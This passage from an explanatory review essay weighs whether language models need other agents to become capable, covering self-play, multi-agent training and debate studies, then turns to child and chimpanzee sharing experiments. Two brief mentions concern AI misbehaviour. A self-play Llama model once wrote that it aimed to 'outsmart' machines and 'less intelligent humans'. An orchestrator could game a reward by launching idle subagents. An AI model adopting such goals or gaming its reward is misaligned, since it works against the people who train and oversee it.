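| Reconciliations | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Checks of a result against the target | −2.3 | +5.8 |

Shifts and conflicts of perspective, the behaviors most like an argument between people, changed by about the same amount in both directions, but accuracy rose about eight times as much as it fell. If simulated disagreement accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, suppressing it should have lowered accuracy much more. The changes in checks and questions match the changes in accuracy better, although the figures for checks are not adjusted for longer traces.

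The particular feature also seems to matter more than conversation in general. Kim and colleagues strengthened 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 other features, and accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher with the conversational ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that appeared to represent reasoning. Depending on the model and data, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers merely inserted a few associated words into unrelated text. They didn't test the feature that Kim and colleagues used. But strengthening a feature that responds to "Oh!" may simply make the model write more words of that kind. A model that has just written "Oh!" or "wait" is likely to go back over its work, which could raise accuracy without any simulated society.

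The training experiments are better evidence, but they have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues matched the problems and final answers in the dialogues and monologues, but not the mistakes. In their sample dialogue, a speaker goes wrong and says "Wait, let me recalculate", while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution and confirms it. A fairer comparison would use monologues that made and corrected the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also report that training on dialogue helped the model learn a very different task, spotting false political headlines. But there they compared it only with a model trained on neither dialogue nor monologue, so training on monologue might have helped as much.

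Every model in the study had also been trained on a great deal of human conversation before the experiments started. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already, and people often write down their doubts as dialogue. *A closer look* raises the possibility that the models use dialogue because their data contain so much of it, and that it only approximates some other good strategy. Removing the dialogue from the original training text would help test this, but doing so thoroughly would be hard because so much human writing is addressed to somebody.

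Evans and colleagues nevertheless write in their essay that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. According to the estimate in *A closer look*, the social behaviors explained about 20% of that advantage, and the analysis behind it can't prove causation. Two of the essay's three authors also worked on the study, so the essay isn't independent support.

If Kim and colleagues are right, though, their findings would fit the view of Vygotsky and Mead that private thought is a conversation a person has learned to have alone. But they would still be evidence against the need for multi-agent training, because one small model developed this way of reasoning without a partner, from text and a reward for correct answers.

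### Do fixed data set a ceiling?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that models have learned a great deal from human text, but they think this approach will reach a limit. Models consume text faster than people can write it, so human culture could become the bottleneck. Models can write more text, but training them on it naively makes them worse, because rare things disappear from the data. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the successor never learns that the bird exists.

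Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore look to interacting agents for new data, which is how they think human culture grew. They also think language removed a physical limit, because people who could store knowledge in each other's heads no longer needed ever larger brains.

When living things combine into a larger unit, the members tend to become simpler, as some of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' own examples show. Mitochondria, which once lived independently, now rely on genes in the cell's nucleus, and some social insects have specialized castes with smaller brains. The researchers treat human culture as an exception, since people remain versatile and move freely between groups. But this pattern is a reason to doubt that putting agents into a society will make each one more generally intelligent, even if the society as a whole achieves more.

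They were right that a fixed collection of text would not be enough, and developers did turn to data that models generate for themselves. But they underestimated how far a single model could get with a reliable way to check its attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try. In 200 tries, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once. A checking program picks out the correct solution, training makes similar solutions more likely, and the model can then solve somewhat harder problems. Unlike the text about the bird, this process adds information that was not in the original data, and that information comes from the checker instead of another agent.

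Recent results in mathematics are evidence against a low ceiling. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (“Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?”) that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force. Mullainathan adds that it also combined ideas already in the literature, as most human mathematicians do. The matrix multiplication result is stronger evidence in one respect, because many experts expected the exponent to be 2, and a system that merely repeated expert opinion would have given the wrong answer.

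Mathematics is also the subject in which answers are easiest to check, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. Somebody had to run an experiment to find out which of OpenAI's proteins would bind, since calculation alone couldn't settle it. Other agents are most clearly useful as a source of data when the model has to learn about the agents themselves, as in bargaining or teaching. A model can't learn from reading about haggling how a particular seller will respond to its offer.

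### Physics up to 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that comes close to measuring the ceiling directly. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. This is a fairer challenge than predicting the double-slit experiment, because Einstein worked mainly from known facts and puzzles and didn't need a surprising new measurement. If the model succeeded, that would show that fixed text and enough reasoning can lead to a fundamentally new theory.

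Several people have tried smaller versions of the test, with poor results so far. Zhang describes a model called Machina Mirabilis, which an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. When the researcher told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the modern idea of photons, but the model did not develop it and failed most of the other challenges. Another team trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because some documents were misdated and contained later knowledge. Such leaks could make a model seem to have discovered something it had only read.

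Failures are also difficult to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies now use to train a model, so a historical model might fail because it was trained on too little text rather than because fixed data imposes a limit. Independent researchers also can't spend as much as the leading companies do. These early attempts are therefore weak evidence of what a model as capable as the best ones of late 2026 would do with the same books.

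Some critics think more text and computing power would not help. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can find patterns in data and increasingly deduce consequences from premises, but are structurally incapable of a third kind of reasoning, inventing the premises, which was Einstein's real achievement. An essay in Huxiu, *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about another version of the test, in which a model whose knowledge ends in 1901 has to come up with special relativity. The essay argues that a model takes its standards of what is reasonable from old texts, and so would not question the assumption that time is the same for everyone.

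Mullainathan and colleagues have some experimental evidence for this worry. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system instead of finding the single correct one. But the model was trained only on orbits, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on everything written about physics. "Structurally incapable" is also a very strong claim about systems that have since introduced new, if small, abstractions in mathematics.

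Zahavy thinks AI needs a model of the physical world in which it can try things out, much as Einstein imagined riding in a falling elevator. Even if he is right, an agent could use such a model without interacting with other agents. To find out whether interacting with other AI models would help, researchers would have to compare one model working alone with a group of models that could argue with one another, giving both the same 1911 library and the same computing power.

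Einstein had help from colleagues, including his old friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who pointed him to the geometry he needed for general relativity. But that geometry was already in print, so a training set of everything published by 1911 would have included it.

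## Language models trained with other agents

A language model can get a long way by reading and by practicing on problems alone. Company might take it further, but researchers use the word "multi-agent" for several quite different arrangements:

- Cooperation at use: several models, or copies of one model, work on a problem together after their training is over.
- Self-play: one model plays both sides of a game and learns from the results.
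- Joint training: several models learn from working with one another.

Studying how trained models cooperate tests only operational necessity, which is whether a model needs other agents while it reasons. Only self-play and joint training can show whether a model needs other agents to become capable.

### Three small games and eight tests

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would get better at mathematics by playing games that involve almost no mathematics. The games were tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and one card per player. The same network played both sides, with an instruction specifying which player it was. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then its move. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

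Some games favor one side. In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, so a win by the second player is better evidence of good play. The researchers therefore kept a running average of the results for each side of each game, and gave the model credit only for the difference from that average. If a win scores 1 and the averages are 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, the first player gets a credit of 0.6 for winning and the second gets 1.4. Without this adjustment, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps and wrote little more than its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

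After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions, and one covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The table shows the average score on the eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
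|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play outperformed imitation for every model. But for Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain (5.7 of 10.5 points), even though a model imitating recorded games has no opponent.

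Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never improved. Playing against random moves did not help. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the learner won no games at first and 62.5% by step 384, while its gains in reasoning leveled off. In self-play, the learner kept winning about 51% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The researchers conclude that an opponent has to keep improving. This comparison is their best evidence that training with another agent helps, but the opponents also differed in difficulty. Gemini was too hard at the start and fairly easy by the end. The researchers didn't test a program that kept choosing puzzles of the right difficulty, which might have worked just as well.

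### New skills or better use of old ones?

The three models at the top of the table gained between 8 and 10.5 points. They are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions or answering questions. The two models at the bottom had already been through such training and gained 2.0 and 1.4. Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as all three games together. The game probably taught the model to work through its options in order, so that it made better use of mathematics it had already read, since a game with three cards can't have taught it much competition mathematics.

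Liu and colleagues' analysis of the models' habits fits this reading. GPT-4.1, another AI model, judged that late in training the self-play model worked through problems case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Learning to do this reliably is an improvement, but ordinary training can teach it too. Across six different games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won an average of 59.5% of matches, and a standard instruction-tuned model without self-play training won 57.6%.

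### One model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model invent puzzles about short computer programs and then solve them. Each puzzle required the model to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A Python interpreter ran the programs and checked the answers.

The model received a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle correctly. It received 1 − *s* for inventing a puzzle, where *s* was the share of its own attempts at that puzzle that succeeded. A puzzle that it solved once in eight attempts therefore earned 0.875, and one that it solved six times in eight earned 0.25. Puzzles that it never solved or always solved earned nothing, so the difficulty rose as the model improved.

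Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialized in programming, rose from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, although the others had trained on problems people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practiced only on code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for one with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained in another team's experiment with human-selected problems.

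Zhao and colleagues call their method self-play because one model both invents puzzles and solves them. The two roles conflict slightly, since the model gets more reward for inventing puzzles it usually fails to solve, but this conflict doesn't seem to matter much. When they trained the general-purpose version of the model only to solve puzzles, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained it in both roles. It scored 39.8 before training, so training it only to solve puzzles produced 80% of the full gain.

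The gains in *SPIRAL* and *Absolute Zero* are about the same size, but the models and benchmarks differ, so the results don't show which method is better. *Absolute Zero* does show that a model can improve this much without an opponent, if it has a supply of suitable problems and a reliable way to check its answers. One worrying result was that the Llama model, which had not trained against a rival, once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." A single passage is weak evidence about a model's goals.

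### Training copies to be different

In *SPIRAL*, the learner's only partner was itself. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained several copies of a model separately so that they would become different from one another. Three copies answered a problem, read summaries of one another's answers and revised their own, and a majority vote decided the result. The researchers used the vote in place of a correct answer when they trained the copies:

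1. Each "generator" learned from those of its own first answers that agreed with the vote.
2. Each "critic" learned from debates in which its last answer agreed with the vote. Some of these had started with a wrong answer, so the critic also learned to correct mistakes.
3. The trained generators and critics then debated new problems, and the process could start again.

Each copy learned from its own answers, so the copies kept different styles of reasoning. The table shows how Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did on 500 competition mathematics problems after one round of training.

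| Arrangement | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, alone | 45.6 |
| Original copies, majority vote | 47.2 |
| Original copies, debate | 53.4 |
| One trained copy, alone | 50.2 |
| Identical trained copies, debate | 56.8 |
| Separately trained copies, debate | 58.8 |

Debate helped most, but it used several times as much computation as a single answer. Training the copies separately added 2.0 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.2. The result is more convincing across the whole study, in which Subramaniam and colleagues tried four models on three sets of problems and the separately trained copies did better than the identical ones in all twelve comparisons. On competition mathematics, the advantage ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 points. This advantage made up 15% of the total improvement over the original model for Phi-3 and 56% for Mistral, a weaker model.

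The advantage of separate copies grew with more training. After five rounds, the separately trained copies of Phi-3 reached 66.0%. A single copy trained on its own output stopped improving after one round and then got worse, because its answers became too similar. Adding randomness to one model's answers did not work as well as training separate copies.

This is the best evidence here that joint training has a benefit of its own, which is variety. But the scores are for debating teams, so they don't show how capable each copy had become by itself. The vote is also a poor substitute for checking the answers, because if most of the copies make the same mistake, they all learn to repeat it. A single model with a program to check its answers might not have declined in the same way.

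### Learning to delegate

A model can also learn to manage others. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a model to split a task into parts and hand them to as many as 100 subagents. The subagents ran on earlier saved versions of the model, and only the orchestrator, the agent that gave out the work, learned.

Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to tell who deserves the credit in a team. A correct final answer may hide one member's mistakes, and a wrong one may come after nineteen members out of twenty did good work. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator could treat their reports much like the results of a web search and learn only when to ask for them. Its reward had three parts:

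reward = *λ*₁ × (launching subagents) + *λ*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part rewarded the orchestrator for launching subagents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. It could collect that bonus by launching subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewarded finished work. Moonshot gradually reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the result.

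The training also limited "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps but only the slowest subagent's steps in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the total is 21, not 43. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide work evenly and save time, but a team can also do far more total work than a single agent with the same limit.

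On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model scored 60.6% alone, 74.9% alone when it could clear its working memory as it filled up, and 78.4% with subagents. Moonshot presents the 17.8-point difference between the first and last scores as a gain from working as a team, but 14.3 of those points were available without subagents. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the score rose from 72.7% alone to 79.0% with subagents, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Speed is a good reason to use a team, but it doesn't mean that the team can solve problems a single agent can't.

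*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found no other company in its sample that had publicly described training an orchestrator this way. Moonshot's next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents. Other companies may well train their models to delegate too, but there is little public evidence of how they do it or how much it helps.

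### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team usually does more computation than the single agent that researchers compare it with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the difference. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read one another's latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens (pieces of words) as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the length of an answer divided by the length of the question and answer together. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 20. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote among 20 independent answers from one model.

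Even a much smaller vote can be more accurate than a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, in which single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5%. A simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Across nine published studies, teams scored on average about 4 percentage points lower than single models that could sample several answers or had a matched budget.

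Discussion can make agents less accurate when most of them start out right. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. If 80% start out right, it falls to 78%, because there are more right answers to lose. With these rates, discussion helps only when accuracy starts below 75%. This may partly explain why better models gain less from teamwork. In the tool-use experiments in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi summarizes them, using a team stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

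*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require connecting several facts. Single agents and teams got the same number of tokens to reason with. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating teams 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29.0% and debating teams 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception at 500 tokens on one set of questions, where it scored 60% alone and 66% in a debate. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini did not reliably use the tokens it was allowed, which may explain the exception.

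They also argue mathematically that a perfect single agent can't do worse than a team that sees the same material. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document did. But real models overlook things in long documents, so a team that divides the reading may still do better.

The evidence is mixed. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave both setups the same number of model calls and found no advantage for the multi-agent one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-tuned teams used computation more efficiently than single agents, especially when several models proposed answers and another combined them. It also found that using a larger model can be better than spending more computation on a smaller one. In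 *WybeCoder* (2026), models wrote programs and proofs that the programs worked. Dividing up the task helped Gemini 3 but made GPT-5 and two Claude models do worse.

Agents have to communicate when each has information the others lack. Suppose three agents each hold a card marked yes or no, and they have to say whether the number of yes cards is odd. No agent can do better than guessing until it knows all three cards. A single agent that saw all the cards could answer easily, so the team is needed only because the cards are split among several agents. The agents also have to use what they hear. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-choice question among debating copies of a model, the copies did worse than random guessing.

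### The teams behind new mathematics

Google nevertheless uses teams of agents for some of its hardest mathematics. In December 2026, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about number systems in which a number can factor into primes in more than one way. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits Cogentic, a multi-agent system. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) (“Google's hidden Gemini 4 cracks a Fields Medal-level number theory problem”) reports that a second team of agents, Aletheia2, also took part, that both teams ran on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, and that the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

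A week earlier, Google had released six papers that Cogentic produced from problem statements without help from mathematicians (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, “Google Research releases six AI-written mathematics papers”). One improved the proven bound, unchanged since 1992, on how long it takes to break large numbers into their prime factors.

Teams of agents can do work at this level. But a team's success doesn't show that one copy of Gemini 4 would have failed with the same computing power and proof checker, or that Gemini 4 became good at mathematics by training with other agents.

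### How to tell the causes apart

When language models are used in teams, they seem to outperform single agents mostly, and sometimes entirely, because they use more computation. During training, practice on many problems with checkable answers can improve a model about as much as self-play does. Training models together has raised scores by a few points because it keeps the models different from one another. None of these studies shows that a language model needs other agents to become generally capable.

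A better experiment would start with copies of one model and train them in four ways, with the same total computing power:

- against frozen opponents, chosen so that the model always wins about half its games
- against copies of itself
- alongside several separately trained models
- alone, on problems that it sets itself

The researchers would then test each trained model alone on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and test teams separately with the same number of tokens. If frozen opponents of the right strength worked as well as self-play, the benefit would come from the difficulty rather than from an opponent that adapts. If separately trained models learned more than copies did, that would support the value of other minds. If the models improved only when working in teams, they would have learned teamwork rather than become more intelligent individually. The experiment should include models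 that have already had a lot of training, because base models can improve for many other reasons.

The experiment would also have to run for a long time. If training with other agents is necessary, and not just helpful, models that train alone should eventually stop improving while the others continue. The published experiments are too short to show this, and their results so far don't point that way. Liu and colleagues report that the gains from self-play began to level off with longer training, while Zhao and colleagues' two larger models, which trained alone, were still improving after 200 steps on standard tests of working out a program's input or output.

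## How children and chimpanzees share after working together

Social interaction might matter more for what an agent values than for what it can do. Humans share more readily than other apes, but chimpanzees also live in groups, so group living alone doesn't explain the difference. To test whether cooperation itself leads to fairness, researchers had pairs of young children and pairs of chimpanzees work together for a reward, then watched how they divided it.

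### Three marbles for one child, one for the other

In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) showed pairs of two- or three-year-olds a long, enclosed board with two marbles at each end. The children wanted the marbles for a game, but could bring the board within reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time. As the board moved, one marble rolled to the other end, so one child got three and the other got one. In the comparison condition, the board was already within reach when the children came in, and the marbles were already divided three to one.

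After the children had pulled together, the child with more marbles often gave one up to make the shares equal. Two-year-olds did this about half the time and three-year-olds about 70% of the time, according to National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*. Children of both ages shared less when they had not worked for the marbles.

The lucky child might only have been returning a marble that had started on the other child's side, so in a second study, with 144 children, all four marbles started in one pile. Some pairs pulled together, some did no work, and in others each child pulled a separate rope to get their own marbles. Three-year-olds shared more after joint work than in the other two conditions, so effort alone did not explain their sharing. Two-year-olds shared about equally often in all three.

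Children might also share so that their partner will keep pulling in later rounds. In a third study, 24 pairs of three-year-olds didn't have this reason to share, because they played only once and knew there would be no more marbles. The lucky child equalized the shares in nine of 12 pairs after joint work and three of 12 after separate work. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the larger study.

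The researchers gave 12 chimpanzees a similar problem with grapes. Two chimpanzees in adjacent rooms pulled a board together, and one grape fell onto a see-saw below it. Whoever got that grape decided whether the shares were equal. The researchers tried three versions:

- Either chimpanzee could tip the see-saw. The unlucky one grabbed the grape in 63% of trials and the lucky one took it in the rest. The lucky one never tipped it toward its partner, and willingly let the partner take it in only 4% of trials.
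- Only the lucky chimpanzee could tip the see-saw. It took the grape for itself in 98% of trials.
- The lucky chimpanzee could give the grape away but could not get it. It gave the grape to its partner in 17% of trials.

In all three versions, chimpanzees shared no more after working together than when the grapes were in place from the start. They had cooperated as well as the children had, so cooperation alone is not enough to make an animal share equally.

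The comparison has some weaknesses. Chimpanzees shared so rarely in the first two versions that an effect of joint work would have been hard to detect. They also never worked separately for their food, although some of the children did so for their marbles. The primatologist John Mitani told National Geographic that the children should have had candy, since marbles may mean less to a toddler than grapes mean to a chimpanzee. Hamann replied that the children loved the marbles and kept them when they had not collaborated. That is a good defense of the results for children, but it doesn't show that the two rewards were equally hard to give up.

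Other experiments found similar results. In *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, chimpanzees that got food did not favor a partner who had helped them over one who had only watched, and whoever was closest got more. In *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, when two partners needed the same tool, children took turns, while one chimpanzee usually monopolized it. However, the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* notes that chimpanzees beg mainly from companions they get along with, so experiments that pair them artificially may underestimate how much they share.

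### Why depending on partners could favor fairness

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the study, attributes the difference to how the two species get food. Chimpanzees mostly feed themselves, even when they travel together. They hunt monkeys in groups, but Tomasello notes in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* that they share the meat under pressure from beggars or with useful allies. Human ancestors came to depend on partners for much of their food, and they avoided partners who took too much.

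Suppose a joint hunt yields four portions, and a greedy hunter takes three while a fair one takes two. The greedy hunter gets more food overall only if others choose him for more than two-thirds as many hunts as the fair one. A chimpanzee that can feed itself loses much less when others avoid it. The argument also depends on others being able to refuse to work with a greedy partner. In a group where nobody had that choice, greedy members could gain more than fair ones however much they all interacted, whether they were apes or AI agents.

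Hamann and colleagues fairly call their results indirect support for this history. Two living species provide only one comparison, and they differ in many ways besides how they forage. The children had also spent two or three years with adults who may have taught them to share. The two-year-olds in the second study did not treat joint work differently, so children could have learned to do so between the ages of two and three.

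The effect may also depend on the partner being present. In *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, children tidied up with a puppet or alone, then divided nine stickers while the puppet was away. They kept an average of 5.4 after working together and 5.7 after working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had only 36 children, and a puppet may seem less deserving of a share than another child. But if children share mainly when the partner can see them, they may care more about staying welcome as partners than about equality itself. That is compatible with Tomasello's account, in which the purpose of fairness was to stay welcome as a partner.

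### Do chimpanzees care what others get?

*Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on whether chimpanzees would feed others when they didn't have to give up any of their own food. Eighteen chimpanzees chose between two options that gave them the same food, but the generous option also fed a familiar chimpanzee in the opposite or neighboring enclosure. At a site in Louisiana, chimpanzees chose the generous option 58% of the time with a partner present and 56% when alone. At a site in Texas, they chose it 48% of the time either way. No individual chose it significantly more often with a partner present.

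The chimpanzees may not have realized that their choice fed the other animal. Silk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the chimpanzees could watch their partners eat and the Louisiana animals had been on both sides of the apparatus. But the experiment did not separately test whether the chimpanzees understood how the partner's side worked.

In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) got a very different result when the partner visibly needed help. One chimpanzee tried to enter a room with food in it, but a chain held the door shut. Only a second chimpanzee, in another room, could release the chain, and it got nothing for doing so. By the last two trials, the second chimpanzee released it 89% of the time. When the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain didn't help, the rate fell to 39%. The nine helpers were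 not related to the animals they helped and never swapped roles with them.

Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suspected that such helping is accidental. A chimpanzee that sees another using a device may become interested in it and operate it, whatever the effect. To test this, they gave 13 chimpanzees a peg to pull out. Pulling it unlocked a partner's food box for six of them and locked the box for the other seven. Both groups pulled the peg more than 80% of the time at first, then quickly lost interest. The chimpanzees next learned to use the box for their own benefit. Those who needed to pull the peg did so 96% of the time, and those who needed to leave it alone never touched it. When a partner was at the box again, both groups rarely pulled the peg.

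*Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, a reply by Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), raises two serious objections. The chimpanzees whose peg locked the box could have learned to feed from it without understanding what the peg did, which leaves useful data from only six animals. And in earlier experiments, chimpanzees helped much more when the recipient signaled a need, but such signals may have been hard to notice here. In *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018) answered that recipients did signal, and that chimpanzees who could have helped were less likely to do so after a signal. Their table doesn't support the second claim, because it shows helping rates of 9% with a signal and 6% without, which is essentially no difference. Both rates are very low, though, for animals that almost always pulled the peg to feed themselves.

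The chained-door results count against the idea that helping is an accident. Melis and colleagues went back to the videos and found that helpers were, if anything, less likely to release the chain when it moved more. If movement had simply attracted their attention, they should have been more likely to release it. It is also unclear how a signal affects the helper. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* notes that signaling could be a way of pestering the helper into giving in, or it could make the recipient's goal clearer or just draw attention to the task.

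Researchers have also disputed experiments in which chimpanzees choose whether to feed others. Victoria Horner and Frans de Waal found that chimpanzees chose a token that fed both themselves and a partner over one that fed only themselves about 59% of the time, as National Geographic's *Charity of the apes* reported. Tomasello told The New York Times (2011) that the result was uninterpretable because the control sessions came last, when the animals might have been tired. He thought chimpanzees are helpful when it doesn't mean giving up food. But Silk's chimpanzees could feed a partner without giving up any food, and they still showed no preference for doing so. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* suggests that some apparent generosity is a preference for whichever side has more food.

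Results may also depend on which chimpanzees researchers test. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) gave three groups at a Zambian sanctuary a button that released juice from a distant fountain. An animal pressing the button could not drink at the same time. The 29 regular users pressed it more as the weeks went on, and more when group members could reach the juice than when nobody could. In about a third of cases they then headed for the fountain, so some probably hoped for a drink. Chimpanzees in the least tolerant group fought more during the experiment and favored their relatives more than those in a more tolerant group did. The study had only three groups and did not assign animals to them at random, but its results suggest that a group's social climate affects how generous its members are.

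Together, these experiments make it likely that chimpanzees sometimes help others on purpose, especially when the need is obvious. None shows chimpanzees dividing food equally because a partner helped get it.

### Offers to a stranger in small-scale societies

People in different societies have different ideas of a fair share, which would be surprising if evolution had fixed the idea in detail. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) compared 15 small-scale societies using the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum worth a day or two's wages and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept it.

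University students usually offer between 40% and 45%, according to a longer report on the project, *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). Average offers in the small-scale societies ranged from 26% to 58%, and people there often seemed to treat the game like something familiar from their lives.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Sharing in everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
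| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 | Hunters share meat partly for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | A large gift puts the recipient in debt and in a lower position |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for everyone to share |

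The Au turned down offers of more than half about as often as unfairly low ones, presumably because they thought accepting would put them under an obligation. The highest offers came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who go to sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more and have to divide what they catch.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people relied on buying and selling, and by how much they gained from working together. These two rankings explained 68% of the variation in average offers. A person's age, sex and wealth made no significant difference. The importance of joint work fits Tomasello's account well, but the study compared so few societies that the 68% is only a rough estimate.

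An offer in this game can reflect fear of rejection as well as fairness. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, therefore also used the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first gives. They tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new, and measured market exchange by the share of calories each household bought. In all their games, people in communities that bought more of their food made higher offers. Where the bought share was 20 percentage points higher, offers were 2 to 3.4 points higher. Christians and Muslims also tended to offer more than people with local religions or none, though this was less certain in the dictator game. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish low offers.

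Henrich and colleagues conclude that markets and world religions spread together with norms for treating strangers fairly. Fairness toward strangers could also have helped markets spread, since people who already trust strangers find it easier to trade with them. A game with cash and an unknown partner measures only how people treat strangers, so a Machiguenga farmer who offers a quarter of the money may still be very generous to his family.

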